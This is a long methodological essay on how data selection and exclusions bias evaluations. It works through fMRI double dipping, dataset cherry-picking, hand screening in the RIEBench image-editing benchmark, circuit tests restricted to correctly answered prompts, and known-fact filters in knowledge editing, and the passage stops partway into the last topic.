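Neuroscientists have had the same problem with brain scans. A functional MRI scanner divides the brain into tens of thousands of small blocks, called voxels, and records a noisy signal from each. Researchers often select the voxels that respond to something of interest and analyse only those. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call using the same data for both steps "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. It distorts the results unless they would be independent of the selection if there were no real effect.

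To show how large the distortion can be, the researchers used brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task people judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scanning runs to select voxels whose activity differed between conditions, then trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier appeared to identify both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

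The researchers got equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. They had kept the training and test runs apart but had used the test runs to choose the voxels. When they chose voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object. The circular selection had therefore produced the entire task result and exaggerated the object result. A team that trains a probe on one half of its prompts and tests it on the other can make the same mistake if it chose the layer or the features using both halves.

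Selecting on a measure related to the reported one can bias the result. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, then tested for a difference between A and B in the same data. The test should have found a false difference about 5 times in 100, but it found one 20 times. Some voxels were selected because noise raised their activity in condition A, and that noise also made A look stronger than B. Someone who selects steering features for formality with one judge and reports another judge's ratings of the same answers could get a similar bias, since an answer that was formal by chance will get high ratings from both.

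Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, or 42%, and couldn't tell for another 20. They did not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted analysis and the distortion may be small.

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) estimated that error in measuring brain activity and personality should keep correlations between the two below about 0.74. Many papers reported higher ones. The researchers asked how the voxels had been chosen in 55 articles and got answers for 53. In 28 of these, the voxels had been picked because they correlated strongly with the personality measure, and the reported correlation came from those same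 voxels. Most of the implausibly high values came from these 28 articles.

To show that such a search always finds something, Vul and colleagues compared ten days of temperatures at a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks and other securities. The securities they selected had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the published correlations were inflated but attributed most of the inflation to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. With ten people, for example, a correlation has to exceed about 0.87 to be significant at the 0.001 level, so any correlation that passes will look very large. The table of steering features supports part of this argument, because the same selection rule causes far less inflation with 400 prompts per feature than with 10. Both accounts are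 reasons to measure each candidate more precisely. A team that can't run more prompts can still get an unbiased score for its selected features by scoring them on prompts held back from selection. Vul and colleagues recommend such a split for brain scans, using half of the data to select voxels and the other half to measure the effect.

Picking the best results is one way to make an analysis circular. According to *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, researchers can also do so by removing outliers or by splitting cases into groups after seeing the data. For example, neurons grouped by a noisy first measurement can seem to change for the same reason as prompts that a team kept after a single casual answer.

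### Choosing which datasets to report

Fresh data doesn't help if a method really works better on the datasets its authors chose. Roque, Soares and colleagues studied this in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), using methods that predict future values, such as sales or traffic, from past ones. They ranked thirteen methods by forecasting error on a collection of common benchmark datasets, then checked whether they could make each method look good by reporting only a few of the datasets.

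By choosing which four datasets to report, reportedly the usual number in published studies, a researcher could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. With six, 77% of the methods could still reach the top three. Informer, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, but it could be made to rank first with a selection of up to five datasets.

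These figures describe what authors could achieve by choosing the best selection after seeing all the results, but they don't show how often anyone does this. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) explains why readers can't easily find out. It describes an intentionally silly classification method that throws away the first quarter of every time series and otherwise works like the standard baseline. The method clearly beat the baseline on twenty selected datasets but was no improvement on the whole archive. Someone who sees only the twenty results can't tell whether the authors chose those datasets before or after running the method.

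The same could happen in a steering paper that reports results for four concepts. New prompts for those four concepts could confirm the scores, because the vectors may work well on them. To find out whether the method works on other concepts, the team would have to report results for every concept it tried, or choose the four before running anything.

### When exclusions do no harm or lower a score

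If the excluded cases would have scored the same on average as the kept ones, leaving them out doesn't change the score but does make the estimate less precise. Losing a third of the prompts at random widens a confidence interval by about 22%.

If the excluded cases would have scored better than the kept ones, the kept-only score is too low. Suppose a team drops 150 prompts because earlier methods already handled them, and its own method would have succeeded on 90% of them. If the method succeeds on 80% of the 300 remaining prompts, its full-sample score would be 83%, about 3 points higher than its kept-only score. Dropping those prompts made the test harder, so the team's score isn't comparable with one from the full set.

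The identity also works for the difference between two methods' scores, if each case is scored as one method's result minus the other's. Exclusions can change both methods' scores without changing this difference. If method A falls from 80% to 67% when the excluded prompts go back in, and method B falls from 70% to 57% on the same prompts, A still leads by 10 points. But if one method falls much more than the other, their ranking can reverse, which is a particular concern when comparing knowledge-editing methods.

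Choosing features doesn't inflate their scores if the choice is independent of the noise in the reported results, as when a team chooses them by their descriptions or by their scores on separate prompts.

Two filters can also cancel each other out. Suppose one filter removes 100 easy prompts, on which the method always succeeds, and the other removes 50 hard ones, on which it succeeds 20 times. The method succeeds on 120 of the 150 excluded prompts, or 80%, the same rate as on the kept prompts. Using both filters therefore leaves the score unchanged, but dropping only the hard prompts would have raised it from 80% to 85%. A team with several filters should calculate each filter's effect separately, especially if someone might later reuse only one of them.

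## Screening image-editing cases by eye

Surkov and colleagues published how many cases they kept for each type of edit when they screened RIEBench, their image-editing benchmark. Readers can use these counts to work out how screening by eye affects a result.

### How RIEBench tests an edit

RIEBench tests SAE features in SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that generates images from text prompts. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt and seed always give the same image.

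Each test case is a pair of prompts that differ in one visual respect. In one pair, the original prompt describes a bunny with big eyes and the edit prompt a pig with big eyes. The model generates both images from the same noise. The test then moves features from the pig's generation into the bunny's, which should make the bunny more like a pig and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

To find the right features, Surkov and colleagues needed to know where each animal was. They used grounded SAM2, a segmentation tool that takes a piece of text and marks the matching part of a picture, called a mask. *Grounded SAM* (2024) describes the approach, in which one model detects the object and another traces its outline. The researchers wrote the text for the masks by hand, in this case "pig" and "bunny".

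Each feature then gets a score:

γ = p/P − b/B

Here p is the feature's average activation inside the pig mask, and P is the sum of these averages over all features. The values b and B are the same quantities for the bunny. Features with high scores are specific to the pig, so the method adds them to the bunny's generation and subtracts the features most specific to the bunny. For comparison, the researchers also moved individual neurons and tried a simple steering method that moves all activations inside the mask without splitting them into features.

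The researchers scored each edited picture with two measures. LPIPS uses a vision network's activations to measure how far the picture has moved from the original. CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, rates how well the picture matches the edit prompt. Stronger edits usually raise both numbers, so the researchers varied the number of features and the strength and plotted one measure against the other. At a given distance from the original, edits made with SAE features matched the prompt better than edits made with neurons or steering, for every type of edit except deleting an object. Failed deletions often moved the object to another part of the picture. Surkov and colleagues also describe the simple steering method as highly effective, so it was not a weak baseline.

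### What the screening removed

The prompts come from PIE-Bench, a benchmark of 700 images covering ten types of edit. *Direct Inversion* (Ju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for methods that edit existing images. Surkov and colleagues left out the "random" type and took the first 50 examples of each of the other nine. They generated both images in each pair with one fixed seed and kept the pair only if all the relevant visual features were present and the masks selected exactly those features. This left 296 pairs.

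Taking the "first 50" examples of each of the nine types gives 410 candidates rather than 450, because four types have only 40 examples, so the "first 50" can only mean all 40. The other five types have 80 each. Ju and colleagues don't list these sizes in their paper. They appear in the folder names of UB-CVML-Group's *PIE_Bench_pp*, the dataset page for an extended version of the benchmark. *ParallelEdits* (2024) introduced that version, which is built on PIE-Bench and also has 700 images. The folder names in the original benchmark's code repository, from cure-lab, give the same sizes for the types they show.

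| Type of edit | Candidates | Kept | Kept share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change object | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| Add object | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| Delete object | 50 | 43 | 86% |
| Change content | 40 | 21 | 53% |
| Change pose | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Change colour | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Change material | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Change background | 50 | 46 | 92% |
| Change style | 50 | 47 | 94% |
| All | 410 | 296 | 72% |

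Screening removed half of the pose changes but only 6% of the style changes. This is probably because a new style affects the whole picture, so the mask is unlikely to select the wrong area. For a pose change, the model has to draw the same animal or person in two particular positions, and the mask has to select the right parts.

Taking the first 50 examples instead of a random 50 may also have affected how many candidates were kept. Ju and colleagues divided each type evenly between artificial scenes, such as paintings, and natural ones, and then divided each half evenly among animals, people, indoor settings and outdoor settings. The original download lists artificial scenes first. If Surkov and colleagues followed that order, the 50 examples from each larger type contain all 40 artificial scenes and only 10 natural ones, probably all of animals. The smaller types would be half natural.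 RIEBench uses only the prompts, but these describe the original images, so the imbalance probably carries over to the new pictures. Surkov and colleagues kept 61% of candidates from the smaller types and 80% from the larger ones, and the mix of scenes could explain part of that gap.

### Whether the screening favours SAE features

The screening excluded cases before any edit, using only the unedited pictures and their masks, and every method ran on the same 296 pairs. Nothing in its design favours SAE features over neurons or steering.

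Screening out pairs with bad masks could change the size of the SAE method's lead over steering. A mask that includes some background affects the two methods differently, because steering moves everything inside the mask while the SAE method moves only the features with the most extreme scores. The SAE method's lead might therefore be larger on the rejected pairs, but it might also be smaller, since a bad mask distorts the scores used to choose which features to move. Finding out which would require running both methods on the rejected pairs.

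The screening would matter more if someone reused the 296 pairs to compare SAE features with an editing method that needs no mask. A segmentation failure can ruin the SAE edit but can't affect the other method, so excluding pairs with such failures would favour SAE features.

Whether a bad mask is a good reason to drop a case depends on the claim being tested. Surkov and colleagues also used RIEBench to study what different parts of SDXL Turbo do, by counting how often the method selected features from each part. One part supplied most of the features for changes of colour, material, background and style, and another supplied most of those for objects, content and pose. If the mask covers a fence instead of the pig, the selected features are uninformative about pigs, so dropping the pair makes sense for this purpose. It also makes sense to drop a pair in which the model never drew a pig.

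The RIEBench result covers only pictures that the model drew correctly and the segmentation tool segmented correctly. Evidence that SAE features can edit pictures automatically has to include segmentation failures, because anyone who relies on automatic masks will encounter them. The result is also better supported for style (47 pairs) than for pose (20 pairs).

Repairing a bad mask loses less information than dropping the pair. PIE-Bench has hand-drawn masks, but they fit its original images, not the new ones SDXL Turbo generates. Someone would have to draw new masks for the rejected pairs, at most 114 of them. The team could then report scores with both automatic and repaired masks, and the difference would show how much segmentation errors affect the score.

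### Why worst-case bounds don't fit these scores

Worst-case bounds on a success rate count every missing case as 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper. CLIP similarity can in theory range from −1 to 1, but real scores fall in a small part of that range. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to steer Stable Diffusion, another image model. The steered pictures had an average similarity of 0.216 to their original prompts and 0.228 to the same prompts with the steered attribute added. They took the 0.012 difference as evidence that steering worked. With 28% of the cases missing, bounds based on the theoretical range would be 0.56 apart, more than 40 times that difference. Even if every missing score had to lie between 0.15 and 0.35, the bounds would still be 0.056 apart. LPIPS is zero for identical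 pictures but has no natural maximum, so its upper bound would be arbitrary.

It is also unclear what score a failed edit should get. If the method changes nothing, LPIPS is zero, the best possible value. Ju and colleagues saw this with the editing method Prompt-to-Prompt, which struggled to add objects, delete objects and change poses. It left those pictures almost unchanged, so they scored relatively well on preserving the original. Pose changes had the highest CLIP similarity of any edit type, at 26.2 compared with an overall average of 25.0. Ju and colleagues suggest that CLIP is barely sensitive to pose, so a picture that still shows the old pose can match the new prompt well.

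The formula for combining kept and excluded cases still works for the average of each measure, so a team that runs the rejected pairs can calculate full-sample averages for LPIPS and CLIP at each setting. If it can't run them, it needs a yes-or-no outcome for each pair, such as a rater's judgement of whether the edited picture shows the requested change and leaves the rest recognisably the same.

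Suppose edits succeeded on 222 of the 296 kept pairs, or 75%. The success rate over all 410 would then be between 54% and 82%. This range would vary greatly by type of edit. If 15 of the 20 kept pose changes succeeded, the rate for all pose changes would be between 38% and 88%. If 35 of the 47 kept style changes succeeded, the rate for all style changes would be between 70% and 76%.

### How to screen by hand

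The team should first write one question for raters to answer about each way a case can fail. For RIEBench, the questions could be whether each picture shows what its prompt describes, whether the two pictures differ in the intended respect, whether the mask covers the relevant area, and whether it covers anything else. Few masks are perfect to the pixel, so the last two questions need tolerances. For example, the mask might have to cover at least 90% of the object, with at most 10% of the mask falling outside it. Raters can practise on PIE-Bench examples that won't be in the test. There are plenty of these, because RIEBench didn't use the 140 random edits or the last 30 examples of each larger type.

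The team should also limit how often anyone may reword the text for a mask. If someone tries one word for the pose changes and ten phrases for the style changes, the share of cases kept for each type will partly reflect how many wordings that person tried.

Two people should then rate every case separately, in random order and before seeing any edited pictures. A rater who knows that an edit failed will look harder for a fault in the mask. Ju and colleagues used two annotators and an auditor to mark the editing areas in PIE-Bench. The same arrangement works for screening, with the third person settling disagreements.

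The raw agreement rate can be misleading because raters agree on some cases by chance. If both keep 70% of the cases, they will agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the raters close. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.64. When kappa is low, the written criteria probably need work, and the raters should revise them and start again before anyone runs an edit.

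Each rejected case needs a reason code. RIEBench's published counts combine pictures that the model drew wrongly with masks that missed, so readers can't tell which problem removed half of the pose changes. With codes, the team can treat each problem according to its claim:

| Reason for rejection | Claim about what features represent | Claim about automatic editing |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts differ in more than one respect | Correct the prompts or drop the case | Correct the prompts or drop the case |
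| The model didn't draw what the prompt describes | Drop the case | Keep it and score the result |
| The mask misses the object or includes other things | Repair the mask | Keep the automatic mask and score the result |
| The tool returns no mask | Draw one by hand | Count a failed edit |

The last row needs a separate rule because the method averages activations over the mask, and an empty mask has nothing to average. In that case, the team can compute the LPIPS and CLIP scores on the unedited picture.

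Trying several seeds helps separate hard prompts from bad luck, because a prompt pair that fails with one seed may pass with the next. If every pair had a 50% chance of passing with each seed, 94% would pass at least once in four attempts. Real pairs will vary, and some may never pass. Keeping the first seed that passes retains more prompts, but the result still covers only successful generations. It is better to fix four seeds in advance, screen every picture pair, and report how many passed for each prompt pair. The analysis should treat the four results as related, because they provide less information than results from four different prompt pairs.

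Finally, the team should run every method on the rejected cases and publish the cases' identifiers. SDXL Turbo generates an image in one to four steps, so running 114 more pairs takes little time compared with the hours people spend inspecting them.

### Evaluations that avoid screening by eye

Some later papers use tests that need less inspection. *Consistent-Inversion* (2026) runs all the methods in its main comparison on the full set of 700 PIE-Bench images. Using the full set is easier for a method that edits existing pictures, because the benchmark supplies both the original images and hand-drawn masks. *SAM-Flow* (2026), which uses a different set of images, labels every editing case with the words that name the area to change and the parts to leave alone. Fixing those words in advance removes the temptation to reword them when a mask looks wrong.

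*ESSI* (2026) edits SDXL Turbo itself, so it is closer to RIEBench. Its test set combines 20 objects with 50 styles, giving 1,000 prompts, and classifiers check which object and style each picture shows. The existing classifiers had trouble telling styles apart in SDXL Turbo's pictures, so the researchers retrained them on pictures from that model. The fixed grid prevents anyone from choosing prompts by eye, although the experiments use only one fixed seed. The classifiers also give yes-or-no answers, which makes worst-case bounds usable if some pictures are missing. But the grid contains no pose changes, the type of edit that lost the largest share of its cases in RIEBench.

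Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, can also inspect cases. *GroundingSuite* (2025) uses them to check the quality of data that includes masks from SAM2. Olson and colleagues used one to name the differences between original and steered pictures, and a team could give it pairs of unedited pictures to check whether they differ as intended. A model can check thousands of cases against the same written criteria, so adding seeds takes little extra work. But it may also make the same mistake every time, for instance by passing pictures with the wrong pose. Two people should therefore rate a random sample of both the kept and the rejected cases, and the team should calculate a separate error rate for each type of edit.

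## Testing circuits on prompts the model answers correctly

Researchers who look for circuits usually pick a task the model does well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists this as the first step of the usual workflow, since the mechanism should then be reliably present. Many studies also drop the individual prompts the model gets wrong. A circuit can score very well on the remaining prompts and still fail to reproduce most of the model's mistakes.

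### How researchers find and score circuits

A common test task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes text such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The correct next word is "Sara", and the typical mistake is to repeat "Courtney".

Researchers often use activation patching to find the components that matter. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes the typical setup, in which researchers run the model on a clean prompt that it answers correctly and on a corrupted version that leads it to a different answer. They then copy one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the output shifts towards the answer from the corrupted run, the component belongs in the circuit. If the model already gets the clean prompt wrong, there is no correct answer for the patch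 to disrupt.

The usual score for a finished circuit is its faithfulness, meaning how closely it preserves the full model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the answer to the corrupted prompt. N is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. If the average logit difference is 5 in the full network, 4.8 in the circuit and 1 with everything replaced, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. Mueller and colleagues repeat the calculation for circuits of many sizes and measure the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025)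 reports that a later competition scored its entries the same way.

Researchers can apply the formula to prompts the model answered incorrectly, as long as a correct answer exists. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes a form of patching that doesn't need a correct answer, because it looks for the components needed to recover the model's own response, right or wrong. Excluding the prompts a model gets wrong is therefore a choice that researchers need to justify.

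### Filters in published work and the share they keep

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models solve prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, to reduce noise and to make sure the circuit they identified contained only components responsible for correct answers. For Llama3-8B, the main model in the paper, the circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four arithmetic operations.

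The paper doesn't report what fraction of prompts passed the filter, but we can estimate it roughly from the models' accuracy on arithmetic prompts. Llama3-8B answered 95% correctly, so the filter removed very few. Pythia-6.9B, an older model, answered 43% of all prompts correctly, but only 4% of subtraction prompts. The team would have needed about 5,000 subtraction prompts to get 100 correct ones for finding a circuit and another 100 for testing it.

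A filter this strict can also change the mix of prompts. Nikankin and colleagues note that half of the valid division prompts have the answer 0, because only the whole part of the result counts. Pythia-6.9B answered 75% of division prompts correctly. If it got all the prompts with answer 0 right, they make up two-thirds of its correct divisions, and a circuit could do well on them by recognising that the first number is smaller than the second.

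Mueller and colleagues apply a stricter filter in the part of their benchmark that tests whether a method can locate a particular variable inside a model, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. They drop an example if the model gets either the original prompt or an altered version wrong. Qwen-2.5, the second-smallest model they tested, correctly answered all the original questions about the colours of objects. When they replaced the answer letters with random ones, its accuracy fell to 52%, so at most about half of those pairs could pass the filter. They don't state such a filter for the benchmark's circuit track.

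*Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a study outside circuit research, shows how to report this kind of filter. It tests whether models that read images update their answers when the image changes. It keeps a task only if the model answers correctly on both images, since a model that can't solve the task might appear to be reusing an old answer. A table shows how the sample shrank from 12,800 combinations of model and task to the 4,159 (32%) that passed.

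### Models that never get the answer right

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to close the brackets in short lines of code. For example, a line ending in "print(str(str(454" needs three closing parentheses, which these models write as a single token. The task had four versions, requiring one to four parentheses. All seven models were almost perfect on the one- and two-parenthesis versions, but all four sizes of GPT-2 scored 0% on four parentheses, and the largest, GPT-2 XL, also scored 0% on three.

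Rai and colleagues looked for a circuit for each model and each version of the task, to compare with their own method. They dropped prompts that the model got wrong, both when searching for a circuit and when testing it. In the search, they replaced the dropped prompts with ones the model got right, so you can't tell from the number of prompts how many the filter removed. GPT-2 Small got 49% of the prompts requiring three parentheses right, so the filter rejected about half of them.

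Where accuracy was zero, no prompts passed the filter, so there was nothing to patch and no way to search for a circuit. The paper reports circuits for 22 of the 28 combinations. Of the other six, five had zero accuracy and the sixth, Llama2-7b on four parentheses, had 1%. The prompts differ only in a three-digit number, so at that accuracy about nine of the 900 possible prompts would have passed the filter.

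Rai and colleagues report each of the 22 circuits at a size where it scored well, with a faithfulness of at least 0.90, their threshold for calling a circuit faithful. The circuits' sizes are therefore more informative than their scores. Every circuit included the feed-forward layers. Beyond those, GPT-2 Small's circuit for one parenthesis needed a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, while its circuit for three parentheses needed 1,264 combinations of head and position.

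Rai and colleagues ranked attention heads by how reliably they favoured the correct token, then amplified the most reliable ones. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. They concluded that the model already had components that favoured the right answer, but that less reliable components outweighed them. They caution that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate how well the method works. Even so, restricting the search to correct answers would have made it impossible to study this competition between components in cases where the model always answered incorrectly.

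### Scoring correct answers and errors separately

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce a model's errors. They divided the prompts into those the full model got right and those it got wrong, then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model in each group. For prompts the model got wrong, the circuit had to give the same wrong answer.

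For IOI, they ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts and scored each answer as a choice between the two names. The model chose the wrong name on 884 prompts. They tested four circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. One was a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads that earlier researchers had assembled by hand, and the other three came from automated search methods. The table gives the results under mean ablation, which replaces activations outside the circuit with their averages over reference prompts.

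| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled by hand | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Because there are only two possible answers, a circuit that fails to reproduce an error must give the correct name. The hand-assembled circuit therefore answered correctly on about 85% of the prompts that the full model got wrong. The faithfulness score does not show this difference. A value above 1 means that, on average, the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the model does.

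Filtering doesn't explain the gap, because the automated methods' search data included both correct answers and errors, and the methods were designed to find circuits that matched the model's output, not the right answer. Errors were rare in the IOI search data, but the gap also appeared where they were common. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2 gave wrong answers on 38% of the examples used to find its circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its correct answers and 54.4% of its errors.

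When Zhang and colleagues gave IOI errors half of the total weight in the ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Why the overall score hides the errors

GPT-2 small makes so few errors on IOI that they barely affect a circuit's average agreement with the model. For example, one circuit might match 99.5% of the model's correct answers and 15.2% of its errors. On a set of 26,000 prompts with 225 errors, the size of one of Zhang and colleagues' test sets, that circuit would agree with the model on about 25,646 + 34 = 25,680 prompts, or 98.8%. It would still agree on 98.6% if it matched none of the errors, and on 99.5% if it matched all of them.

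A rule that always picks the correct name contains no information about GPT-2, yet it would agree with the model on 99.1% of these prompts, more often than the circuit does.

The model answers only 0.9% of the prompts incorrectly, so dropping them would barely change the average. But they matter for testing whether the circuit explains the model's behaviour, because they are the only prompts on which a circuit that matches the model would give a different answer from one that solves the task.

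### Close decisions

Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, and a small difference between circuit and model can change the answer when the top two scores are close. A circuit might therefore fail to reproduce the model's errors simply because they are close calls. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured each prompt's margin, the difference between the model's two highest answer scores. They paired each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 of the error's.

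Pairing correct answers with errors shrank several gaps on the science questions and reversed at least one. For Llama-3.1 on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of the errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers paired with errors. The original gap therefore came from comparing close calls with easy ones. For Gemma-2 on an easier set of questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at three circuit sizes.

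Margins explain much less on IOI. The hand-assembled circuit matched 94.9% of the paired correct answers and 14.8% of the paired errors. For EAP-IG, the gap between these two rates fell from 57 to 40 points.

Matching also excludes errors that have no partner with a similar margin. On IOI, 805 of the 884 errors had one. On a subtraction task, only 20 of 56 did, so the matched result for subtraction covers a minority of the errors.

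### Circuits that match errors as well as correct answers

One circuit matched the model's errors more often than its correct answers. In the docstring task, a small model has to name the next argument in the description of a Python function, and it gets about a third of the prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, EAP-IG's circuit matched 69.4% of these errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. Circuits therefore don't always match errors poorly, although this one wasn't especially good at reproducing either group.

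A small gap can also reflect low agreement on correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced activations in the hand-assembled docstring circuit with those from another prompt instead of averages, the gap fell from 41 points to 8. This happened because agreement on correct answers dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%, while agreement on errors hardly changed. Reporting only the gap would make this look like an improvement.

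### Restoring the missing parts

Zhang and colleagues also used a separate set of prompts to search for attention heads that would help the hand-assembled IOI circuit reproduce the model's errors without losing many correct answers. They added 63 combinations of head and position, then tested the larger circuit on the 26,000 prompts.

With the larger circuit, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a similar structure raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name raised it to 20.4%, with the same loss of agreement on correct answers. The larger circuit therefore captures something about which particular prompts the model gets wrong.

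The errors come partly from the object in the sentence, which affects the name GPT-2 small predicts even though what someone gives should have no bearing on who receives it. The researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with the version from a prompt where the object was "snack". This restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

Overall agreement barely changed, rising from 98.6% to 98.7%, because the larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors but lost 106 correct answers, a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000. The true loss of correct answers may be somewhat larger. On a fresh set of 5,200 prompts it was 0.85 points, above the researchers' limit of half a point.

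### Tasks with too few errors

Zhang and colleagues also had to exclude the benchmark's addition task, which had only seven errors in its public test set, and its colour questions, which had only five. With seven errors, each one changes the agreement rate by 14 percentage points. They left out another task, on which earlier researchers had reported perfect accuracy.

These exclusions are sensible, but they limit the results to tasks that a model fails often enough to measure. The parentheses study, by contrast, could not find circuits where a model failed every time.

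For addition, more prompts might have solved the problem. The benchmark also has 4,920 validation prompts for addition, which would contain about 34 errors at the same rate. That is enough to distinguish 15% agreement from 75%.

### Whether a circuit needs to explain errors

Circuit researchers can reply that they only set out to explain how models succeed. Nikankin and colleagues give this reason for keeping only prompts the model answers correctly, and the filter is acceptable for a claim about success. Mueller and colleagues treat explaining success as one of two legitimate goals. Their benchmark has one score for finding components that improve performance and another for matching the model's behaviour, which includes finding components that harm performance. They recommend the second score when the aim is to explain the full algorithm.

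This is a good defence of the filter, but it doesn't settle whether the circuit describes the model. On prompts the model got right, agreeing with the model and giving the correct answer are the same thing. A test restricted to these prompts can show that the circuit can do the task, but not that it does the task the way the model does. Some of the components the circuit omits may also be active on these prompts but be outweighed by others. Rai and colleagues found this kind of competition between reliable and unreliable components.

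Zhang and colleagues call matching the model's errors necessary but not sufficient for explaining its behaviour, since a circuit could reach the same wrong answer by a different route. Matching errors isn't strictly necessary for a claim limited to the model's correct answers, but it is still the easiest available way to check whether the circuit has left something out.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The prompts it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons supported the right answer slightly less. This is evidence about why the model fails, though it doesn't show whether their circuit would fail on the same prompts.

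The reply is weakest when a paper's claim extends beyond the prompts the model answers correctly. A sentence such as "the circuit explains the model's behaviour on this task" also covers the model's errors, which make up 5% of arithmetic prompts for Llama3-8B but more than half for Pythia-6.9B.

### How to test a circuit on both groups

Before scoring any circuit, the team should run the full model on every prompt and separate the prompts the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. This split then stays the same for every circuit, circuit size and method of replacing activations. The team can search for the circuit using only the prompts the model answers correctly, but it should keep the others for testing.

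The team should aim for at least 100 errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either way. If errors are rare, it can run the model on a much larger pool of prompts, keep all the errors and a sample of the correct answers, and weight the results when calculating an overall rate. If the model makes no errors, the team should say that it couldn't test the circuit on errors.

The team then scores each group separately and reports both rates along with the gap between them. If there are more than two possible answers, it should also report how often the circuit corrected the model's error and how often it made a different error. A rule that always gives the right answer is a useful baseline for overall agreement. Scoring several circuit sizes shows whether a gap is specific to one of them.

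Next, the team matches errors with correct answers that have similar margins, and reports how many errors it could match. If the gap disappears, the circuit has trouble with close decisions in general. If the gap remains, the circuit is probably missing something that contributes to the errors.

Finally, researchers should state which prompts their claim covers. For the hand-assembled IOI circuit, they could write: "On prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly, the circuit gives the same answer 99.5% of the time under mean ablation. It reproduces 15% of the model's errors, so we do not claim that it explains them."

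## Testing knowledge edits on known facts and successful edits

Researchers who test knowledge edits often keep only facts the model knew beforehand, much as circuit researchers keep only prompts the model answers correctly. Some also keep only the edits that worked. Filtering for known facts depends only on the unedited model, so every editing method is tested on the same facts. But filtering for successful edits can leave each method with a different set, which can change which method looks best.

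### Why follow-up questions need filters

Suppose a team edits a model to output that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami. The basic check is to ask which team Messi plays for. A harder test is to ask for a fact that should also change, such as the league he plays in, or one that should stay the same, such as his date of birth. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the changes that follow from an edit its ripple effects, and they built the RippleEdits benchmark to test them.

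A model can get a follow-up question wrong for reasons unrelated to the edit. If it never knew which league Inter Miami plays in, it can't work out Messi's new league. Similarly, a wrong answer about Messi's date of birth doesn't show that the edit erased anything if the model never knew the date. A known-fact filter removes such questions before the edit, so the result covers only consequences that the model had the knowledge to work out. This is reasonable in a test of whether edits spread.

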